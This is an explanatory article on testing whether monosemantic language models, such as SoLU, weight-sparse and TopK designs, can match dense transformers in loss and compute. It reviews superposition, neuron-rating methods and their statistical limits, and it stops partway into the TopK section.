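# How to test fairly whether monosemantic language models can match dense ones

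## What is being compared, and why superposition predicts a cost

A monosemantic language model is a language model whose internal parts each respond to one property of the text. Ordinary language models do not seem to be like this. Researchers who look for what activates a single neuron often find several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out how a model arrives at its output. Some researchers have tried to build models with cleaner parts, and they disagree about how much capability such a model must give up. A fair test needs two models. The candidate model is the one whose builders claim monosemantic units, a unit being whichever part has to carry the one meaning, most often a neuron. The baseline is a dense model, which here means an ordinary transformer trained without any constraint on what its units respond to. (Elsewhere "dense" often means only that a model uses all its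 parameters on every token.)

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result, then adds that result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream.

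A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the word "it" can pick up information about the noun "it" stands for. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through an activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back into the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. The simplest activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Normalization steps such as LayerNorm rescale a vector to a standard size, so vectors that point the same way but differ in length come out equal.

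Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise per token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of ½, the surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats; if it gave a probability of 1, the surprise is zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a loss of ln 2 has a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

Asking what a single number means makes more sense in some of these places than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, points out that one can rotate the axes of a representation like the residual stream and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes. The individual coordinates of such a representation therefore have no special meaning. An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on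 each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons, though they need not.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "text in French". A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a server). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons to 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues, which predates language models of this kind.

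Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the last, which says a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit this is slightly circular. Without an agreed definition, any count of a neuron's meanings is also imprecise.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. According to the hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A layer of 1,000 neurons that holds 10,000 features cannot give each feature its own neuron.

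Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two features on perpendicular axes and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers the original code. They also review work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialization places several features on one neuron even though the layer has more than enough neurons for all the features. Some of the overlap that researchers count as superposition may instead come from words with more than one meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that neurons overlap more on one word with two meanings (the "bank" of a lender and of a river) than on two words with one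 meaning.

The cause of the mixing matters a great deal when comparing models. Mixing that comes from an accident of initialization might go away without hurting performance. But if the cause is superposition, the mixing is useful, and a model without it has to get the same benefit some other way.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. The input x lists the strengths of several features, each usually zero. The share of zeros is the sparsity. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx and reconstructs it approximately as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is an adjustable offset called the bias. Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction representing feature i. The training loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

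Without the ReLU, two terms govern the loss:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second term, interference, rises when two features' directions overlap, because each feature then produces a small false reading of the other. In a linear network, representing an extra feature always raises the second term by at least as much as it lowers the first. The ReLU changes this balance by setting negative false readings to zero.

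How a trained network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose the five features matter equally and exactly one is active, at strength 1. Storing two features and dropping three gives an error of 1 whenever a dropped feature is active, or 0.6 on average. Storing four features as two opposite pairs loses only the fifth, for an average error of 0.2. In the pentagon, each direction overlaps its two neighbors by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the two far corners by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. A linear read-out picks up all four overlaps and has an error of 1.5, much worse than dropping three features.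 A ReLU removes the two negative readings, which lowers the error to 0.19. Adding a bias of about −0.2 reduces the remaining false readings and lowers the error to about 0.06. With the best bias, the opposite pairs still have an error of 0.16.

The pentagon fails when features are active together. If two features that are not neighbors are both active at full strength, each registers at only 0.19, and the inactive feature between them registers at 0.62. When each feature is active 20% of the time, 26% of inputs have two or more active features and 41% have exactly one. When each is active 10% of the time, those figures fall to 8% and 33%, and the pentagon becomes the better arrangement.

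Rare features benefit most from sharing dimensions. In the smallest case Shi and colleagues work through, the network has one dimension for two features, each present with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an error of p, while storing both in opposite directions gives an error of 2p². For features present 1% of the time, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Many features of language seem to be much rarer than this. Elhage and colleagues give themselves as an example, since their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

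The same thing happens when the network has to compute with its neurons as well as store features. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Every neuron was monosemantic when the features were always active, and highly polysemantic when each feature was active one time in a thousand. At frequencies in between, many neurons had a primary feature that produced their largest activations and secondary features that produced smaller ones. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would call such a neuron monosemantic, so a claim of monosemanticity has to state the range of activations it covers.

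Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing activation, but this raised the loss. They expected that a language model without superposition would also perform worse, possibly much worse, than one with superposition and the same number of neurons.

### Monosemantic toy models at equal loss

The penalty may be smaller when neurons are plentiful. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to recover 512 sparse features from a random projection into 64 dimensions, using a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its strongest response to any one feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all features. Networks that differed only in learning rate reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the most monosemantic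 of these networks, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suggested a way to produce them deliberately. The researchers started all biases near −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and let gradual decay raise the biases until training began to take effect. Nearly all the resulting networks were highly monosemantic, with comparable loss. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained in each network, roughly one per input dimension, and together they computed an approximate linear correction to the output.

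The more monosemantic networks needed more neurons to match the others. Their loss was slightly higher with 256, 384 or 512 neurons, but lower when there were more neurons than features. Every extra neuron requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by deleting connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers were better at equal compute. The results also depend on sparsity. Once the average input contained about twice as many active features as there were input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

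So monosemantic neurons can achieve equal loss, at least on a task with 512 known features and a layer with twice that many neurons. We don't know how many features a language model needs, and a layer with more neurons than features may be infeasible. The toy networks were also trained on squared error, unlike language models.

### When two meanings give a lower loss than one

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, several of whom had worked on the toy models, at first expected that they could build monosemantic language models by accepting a higher loss. They pushed training toward sparse activations and in the extreme case allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic even in that case, where superposition is impossible because it requires several neurons to be active at once.

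They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

| What turns the neuron on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Loss on D | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A or B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

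In the first row, the model predicts perfectly when the neuron is on and has to guess among three tokens when it is off. In the second row, it always has to guess between two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. The polysemantic neuron does worse on A but better on every other token, and its average loss is lower. A and B don't need to be related for this to hold, and pairing A with C would give the same average.

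A neuron that is either on or off can lower the loss by at most the entropy of its signal, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron reserved for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.008 nats per token, while a neuron that covers a group of features that together occur on half of all tokens can lower it by up to 0.69.

The result changes if we score the same four-feature case by squared error, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Both rows then score exactly ½. This fits Bricken and colleagues' remark that training on squared error may not favor the polysemantic solution, and it is one reason to be careful about applying the toy results to language models.

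They concluded that changes of architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned instead to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down the activations of an already trained model into a larger set of cleaner directions. The calculation alone supports a weaker conclusion. If the model has three neurons, one each for A, B and C, and represents D by leaving all three inactive, the loss is zero with no polysemantic neurons. The argument holds only if there are more features than the available units can represent separately. This is probably true of language, though nobody has counted the features.

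Even the weaker claim changes how a test has to work. Allowing only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time guarantees something about the layer's geometry, but not about what its neurons mean. A candidate model's design therefore doesn't prove that its units are monosemantic, so someone has to measure whether they are.

### Three predictions

The arguments lead to different expectations for the compute multiplier, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach the candidate's loss, divided by the compute the candidate used. A value of 1 means parity, and 0.5 means the dense model needs half as much compute as the candidate.

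If the counterexample describes language models in general, monosemantic models will always fall short of dense ones. No truly monosemantic candidate will then reach 1, and any that seems to will turn out to have polysemantic units somewhere.

Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect that better design would shrink the performance gap between monosemantic and dense models. They argued that a monosemantic model may need several times as many neurons, but that the real constraint is computation, and a model need not compute every neuron for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons are grouped into blocks, called experts, and only a few blocks run at a time. If inactive neurons required no computation, each polysemantic neuron could be split into several dedicated ones without increasing the total computation. They called that limiting case too optimistic, but used it to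 argue that competitive models without superposition remain plausible. Their disagreement with the later counterexample is largely about how many units a model can practically have.

The third possibility is that making a model monosemantic does not hurt its performance. The equal-loss networks of Jermyn and colleagues suggest this, as does accidental mixing in a layer with spare capacity. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that many architectures might perform about equally well but differ widely in how easy they are to interpret. Some researchers now go further and claim that most neurons in dense models already have one meaning. If they are right, a candidate that matches the dense model's loss may have no cleaner units than the dense model, so a score for the candidate's units means little unless the baseline's units are measured the same way.

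## Softmax Linear Units, the first size-matched comparison

Anthropic published *Softmax Linear Units* in June 2022, before the toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. The two models in a pair had the same size and differed only in the activation step of their MLPs. Their losses were nearly equal. The researchers also rated neurons from both models without knowing which model each neuron came from, and found more neurons with an apparent meaning in the models with softmax linear units. But there were signs that many features had moved into weak activations, which the ratings did not cover.

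### How SoLU suppresses spread-out activity

Many transformers at the time used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid depends on that neuron alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

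The softmax values add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves little of the total for the others. For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the output is about (2, 0, 2, 0).

SoLU shrinks a vector more when its activity is spread across more neurons. It barely changes (4, 0, 0, 0), which becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The second vector goes from half the length of the first to less than a seventh. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while one that uses many neurons loses most of it. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would push features to line up with neurons during training.

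### Loss and downstream tasks at equal size

A SoLU model without other changes performed like a dense model 30–50% smaller, and the penalty grew with model size. If both models train on the same number of tokens, that is a compute multiplier of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, thinking it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With it, SoLU models matched dense models of the same size, and all the main results use models with this extra LayerNorm.

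The dense baselines followed the transformer design in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). In that design, the number of dimensions in the residual stream is 128 times the number of layers, and each MLP has four neurons per residual stream dimension. The 16-layer model, with 810 million parameters, therefore has about 131,000 neurons, and the 64-layer model has about 2.1 million. Each SoLU model had the same size and training settings as its baseline.

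Elhage and colleagues expressed small differences in loss as differences in model size. They used the trend across model sizes to estimate how large a dense model would have to be to match the SoLU model's loss. From 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, the estimate was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the SoLU model's actual size, and it was 1.01 times at the largest size. Total losses were 1.6 to 3 nats. In most cases they differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, and the researchers thought the differences were probably noise. If 5% of size corresponds to about 0.01 nats, then a penalty of 30–50% corresponds very roughly to 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The extra LayerNorm had therefore removed a gap around ten times as large as the differences that remained.

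Elhage and colleagues did not tune either kind of model for this experiment. But the baseline's settings came from earlier work with dense models, so they argued that the comparison, if anything, understates how well SoLU can do. SoLU also slowed training by less than 1%. This is a reasonable defense, but the comparison lacks one control, a dense baseline with the extra LayerNorm. If the LayerNorm would also have improved a GeLU model, then SoLU itself hurts performance despite the equal losses. The researchers did train a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm and without SoLU, but they used it for the neuron ratings and left it out of the loss comparison.

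A model can match another's loss and still be weaker in one area, so the researchers ran seven downstream tests: Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), arithmetic, TriviaQA, and the question sets ARC, OpenBookQA, MMLU and HellaSwag. Most scores were similar. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and the dense model at TriviaQA, with no general trend. Trivia facts are presumably rare features, which benefit most from superposition, so a loss of capacity might well show up there first. However, two differences in opposite directions among seven tests are too little evidence to establish that.

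Another experiment suggests that SoLU models may hold less information than their scores indicate. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) attached the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between the two residual streams. The models had only three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, SoLU layers feeding into GeLU layers gave a higher loss than GeLU layers feeding into SoLU layers. The researchers conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers.

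Part of this asymmetry may arise because SoLU layers are easier to attach to. When Brown and colleagues joined each model to a copy of itself, the SoLU model lost less than the GeLU model did. But both mixed pairings did worse than a GeLU model joined to itself, and Brown and colleagues take this to mean that ease of attachment can't explain the whole penalty. It is still unclear how much of the difference between the two mixed pairings comes from capacity.

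### What the neuron ratings found

For each neuron, an evaluator looked at about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. The evaluator had one to two minutes to find a theory of what made it fire, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The evaluators were among the paper's authors, so they saw neurons from both models in random order and without labels to keep them from favoring their own models.

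"Softmax Linear Units" reports interpretability ratings for 60 neurons from each of ten models, one dense and one SoLU at each of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and for another 60 from the LayerNorm-only model. Up to 40 layers, about 35% of the dense models' neurons and 60% of the SoLU models' neurons seemed interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% (20 of 60) for the dense model and 42% (25 of 60) for the SoLU model.

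Elhage and colleagues cited the consistent gap as evidence of a real effect. The 95% confidence intervals below treat the neurons as random samples. For one pair of smaller models, the standard error of the difference is √(0.35 × 0.65/60 + 0.60 × 0.40/60) ≈ 0.088, so the interval extends 1.96 × 0.088, or about 17 percentage points, to either side.

| Models | Neurons rated on each side | Dense | SoLU | Difference in points (95% interval) |
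|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair with 1 to 40 layers | 60 | 35% | 60% | 25 (8 to 42) |
| All four such pairs together | 240 | 35% | 60% | 25 (16 to 34) |
| The 64-layer pair | 60 | 33% | 42% | 8 (−9 to 26) |

The gap in the smaller models is probably not due to chance, since four pairs showed about the same gap. The 64-layer result is much less clear. Its interval includes zero and, barely, the 25 points found in the smaller models, so SoLU may not have helped at this size, or it may have helped as much as it did in the smaller models. A test would need about 500 neurons from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points.

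Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters. The ratings do support a drop in the SoLU models' own rate, from 60% to 42%, with an interval for the drop of about 4 to 32 points. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, in which case each neuron might still have one meaning. They also allow that something about deep models or their training could weaken SoLU's effect.

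A random sample of 60 neurons is as informative about a model with two million neurons as about one with a hundred thousand, but it can't show much about the parts of a model. In the 64-layer model, that is less than one neuron per layer, and a type of neuron that makes up 1% of the total has a 55% chance of being missing from the sample. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs or between evaluators. Two evaluators found about 40% of the dense neurons interpretable and the third found about 20%, though all three put SoLU near 60%. The third seemed to apply a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations.

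The LayerNorm-only model scored about halfway between its dense and SoLU counterparts, which suggests that the extra LayerNorm accounts for some of the gain in interpretability. This is weak evidence because it rests on only 60 neurons. If the dense model is at 35% and the LayerNorm-only model is at 47.5%, the difference between them could be anything from −5 to 30 points, so LayerNorm alone might account for none of the gain or all of it.

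Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models without systematically comparing them to dense ones. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. They could check this interpretation against the neuron's output weights, because a neuron in a one-layer model only raises or lowers the probabilities of particular next tokens. This neuron raised the probabilities of tokens made of random mixed-case letters and lowered those of common English words. In larger models, three early neurons responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. The researchers had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models despite much effort, so they found the SoLU models a practical improvement. They did not vouch for most of these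 individual interpretations, which they had examined only briefly.

### How LayerNorm restores small activations

The repair that made SoLU competitive also weakens the case that the model has become more monosemantic. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / std(v)

LN then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry, which do not affect the argument. Multiplying v by a positive number α also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by α, so LN(αv) = LN(v).

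SoLU divides every neuron's x · exp(x) by the same positive number, S = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / S) = LN(x · exp(x))

S makes neurons in SoLU suppress one another, but the LayerNorm cancels it almost exactly, so it has almost no effect on what the model computes afterward. (The cancellation is inexact because implementations add a tiny constant to the LayerNorm's denominator.) S does affect the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the evaluators rated.

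For example, suppose there are four neurons. One feature uses only the first, with the input (4, 0, 0, 0), and another uses the second and third together, with the input (0, 1, 1, 0).

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature is about seven times weaker than the other one. After LayerNorm the two vectors both have a length of 2, because LayerNorm gives any vector of n entries the length √n. (The exception is a vector whose entries are all equal, such as (1, 1, 1, 1). LayerNorm turns it into zeros.)

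The exponential still matters because it makes strong inputs count for more. In the input (4, 1, 1, 0), where both features are present, the 4 produces a value 80 times as large as each 1 does. The neurons of the spread-out feature end up only 0.03 above the inactive fourth neuron, compared with 2 when that feature is alone. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models therefore have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features that share neurons have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active.

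### Evidence that features moved into weak activations

To test this, Elhage and colleagues collected text examples that activated a neuron at many different levels, and compared the examples from before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the apparent meaning after the LayerNorm, especially at low activation levels.

One of the researchers also checked a single neuron closely. It responds to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fit this description, and among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and he knew which side each example came from, but the researchers considered the effect too striking to be an artifact. The result matches what the derivation predicts,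 but one neuron sorted by one person is very little evidence of how common the effect is.

Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm allowed them back. Elhage and colleagues saw this as circumstantial evidence for superposition, which they said probably explains at least part of the recovery. LayerNorm may also have made training easier, as they had originally intended, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Training without normalization would at least prevent spread-out features from returning through LayerNorm.

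Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU study, later released pairs of small SoLU and GeLU models and asked other researchers to look for the effect. In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023), a list of open problems, he suggested looking for neurons with low activation before the LayerNorm and a large direct effect on the output. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried this with a one-layer SoLU model at a hackathon, in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023). They removed weak activations after the LayerNorm and recorded the change in loss, but found no distinct group of weak neurons with large effects. They also found that at positions where the MLP as a whole mattered but no single neuron stood out, LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations any more than elsewhere.

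Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and left the question open. They warn that they had not checked their results carefully. Their search for individual weak neurons could also miss the effect, because removing one neuron would barely affect a feature that uses a hundred. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, which remains the usual reading of SoLU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests from this episode that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive for superposition.

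### Why the strongest activations are a poor guide

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the study saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least in models designed to have clean strong activations. They no longer recommend the method as a guide for designing monosemantic models.

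The derivation shows that SoLU may affect which snippets evaluators see. Suppose a neuron in a layer of four has an input of 2. If the other three inputs are 0, its SoLU activation is 1.4. If they are also 2, its activation is 0.5. GeLU would give nearly 2 in both cases. With SoLU, an example that also activates other neurons therefore ranks lower among the neuron's strongest activations, and an evaluator who sees 20 snippets may never reach it. The drop comes from the division by S, which the LayerNorm cancels. With x · exp(x) in place of SoLU, the model would compute the same output, but the neuron's activation would be about 14.8 in both cases and the two examples would rank equally. Some of the 25-point gain could come from how SoLU ranks snippets, and we can't tell how much from the ratings.

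Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem in their later work by examining the full range of activations. One of the features they extracted with a sparse autoencoder responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens that activated the feature above 5, but only 25% of those that barely activated it. An evaluator who saw only the strongest examples would have judged the feature almost perfectly specific.

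## Candidate models since 2023 and what each was compared with

SoLU changed only one activation step in each layer of the transformer. Later candidates change more. Some force most of the weights or activations to zero, some replace each MLP with a very large pool of tiny experts, and one company passes the model's output through a layer of named concepts. Their builders also chose different baselines. One group compared models of equal loss, another used equal compute, and a third kept width, depth and training data the same, so nobody can rank the candidates on a single scale.

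### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept across many channels or neurons.

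The weight-sparsity constraint also makes single channels worth interpreting. The axes of a dense model's residual stream are arbitrary, but rotating them in a weight-sparse model would make zero weights nonzero and break the constraint.

The models follow the GPT-2 design and were trained only on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the share they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also made biases and token embeddings sparse, and limited activations less strictly, allowing about one value in four to be nonzero.

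Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges in the model that carries out one task. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual stream channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

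The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense baseline with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference may arise because the algorithm removes nodes but the main score counts edges. If ten channels and ten neurons remain, all 100 weights between them count as edges in a dense model, while in a sparse model many of those weights are already zero and aren't counted. A count of nodes would be less sensitive to this.

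Comparing models at equal loss shows whether a sparse model is easier to read than an equally capable dense one, but it doesn't account for compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense models to train and run. That is a compute multiplier between 0.001 and 0.01, far lower than SoLU's, even without SoLU's extra LayerNorm.

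Making the units cleaner accounts for only part of this penalty. Without special software, a chip multiplies by zero just as it multiplies by any other number, and in the sparsest models 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. Many neurons also died during training, meaning they stopped responding to anything. Gao and colleagues think both problems can be reduced, but they don't expect networks with scattered zeros ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

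When the model's size is fixed, fewer nonzero weights give smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both interpretability and capability. The researchers have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They measured capability only as loss on Python code and did not test knowledge, reasoning or ordinary prose.

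### Whether the nodes in small circuits have one meaning

A small circuit shows what a node does in one task, but the same node may do something else in another. Gao and colleagues looked into this by interpreting three circuits by hand, which took about one working day each. They chose circuits that seemed simple.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The four central components have 41 edges in all, and the 32 that the circuit doesn't use may matter only on other kinds of text. When the researchers checked the nodes on the whole training distribution, some had exactly one meaning and others did not.

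Circuits for more complex tasks were less tidy, with concepts often spread over several nodes that also served other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful to any model, in which case full monosemanticity would always reduce performance somewhat, much as Bricken and colleagues argued. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders often have millions.

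There is good evidence that at least one circuit describes what the model really does, because the description correctly predicted new errors. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would raise it. Both caused errors in the model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

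For the other circuits, the evidence is mostly that freezing everything outside the circuit preserves performance on the task and freezing the circuit destroys it. The researchers caution that freezing nodes at their average activation can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text, where the remaining nodes might do the task differently from the intact model. They think full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

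Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps to translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to output the other type. This method could help researchers study dense models, but it doesn't produce a monosemantic competitor, since the dense model still does the computation.

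### Interpreting individual weights

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), scored the weights themselves and applied the same test to dense models. It used four models. One was a code model from Gao and colleagues. Two were models that Drori had trained on the SimpleStories dataset, which have the same architecture but differ in that about 98% of the weights in one are zero. The fourth was Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

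For each sampled weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each as a short piece of Python code that returns true or false at every position. The researchers then tested each description f by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it only where f is true:

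recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

Here CE₀ is the intact model's loss, ΔCE is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and CE_f is the loss with the weight restored where f is true. The inverse score uses the same formula with the weight restored only where f is false. A description's final score is the smaller of its recovery score and one minus its inverse score, and a weight counts as interpretable if that score is at least 0.75.

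For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The final score is 0.8, and the weight passes. A description that is always true would get a perfect score, so the researchers rejected any that applied to more than half the positions.

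The sample included only nonzero weights from the MLPs. The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that passed on the text used to write the description, on new text, and under a stricter test that required a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Original text | New text | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
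| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The stricter test is the safest one to rely on, because even Pythia-70m reaches 12% on the original text.

Drori's pair is the most useful comparison, since the other two models learned from different text. On the stricter test, the two models in the pair differ by 8.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 11. They have the same architecture but may differ in capability, because a model that has lost 98% of its weights would normally have a higher loss. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can have clean weights without losing capability.

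The measurement may also disadvantage the dense model. It spreads its computation over roughly 50 times as many weights, so removing any one of them usually changes very little. Small effects are harder to measure, and the stricter test rejects weights with unreliable scores. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim addressed this by comparing weights with effects of similar size, and the sparse models still did better. But the sparse models did best on weights with large effects, about a quarter of which passed, and the dense models had hardly any weights like these.

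Even in sparse models, most nonzero weights remained unexplained. If Drori's sparse model has one-fiftieth as many nonzero weights as its dense counterpart, it has about 54 times fewer unexplained weights, and nearly all of that reduction comes from having fewer nonzero weights.

A weight can also pass the test without having a single meaning. A description can be a list of tokens, and the language model was instructed to favor coverage over elegance. Code that returns true for "cat" or an opening bracket could score well if the weight matters in exactly those two cases. The weight would then be predictable but polysemantic. A reader would have to look at the descriptions to see how often this happens.

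### TopK LM and sparse activations

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) limited activations much more severely in *TopK Language Models*. At the end of every layer except the last two, their TopK LM keeps the 64 largest values of the hidden state and sets the others to zero. The hidden state has 1,024 or 2,048 values, each of which is a unit. During the first fifth of training, the researchers moved gradually from dense to sparse activations, which helped the models learn.

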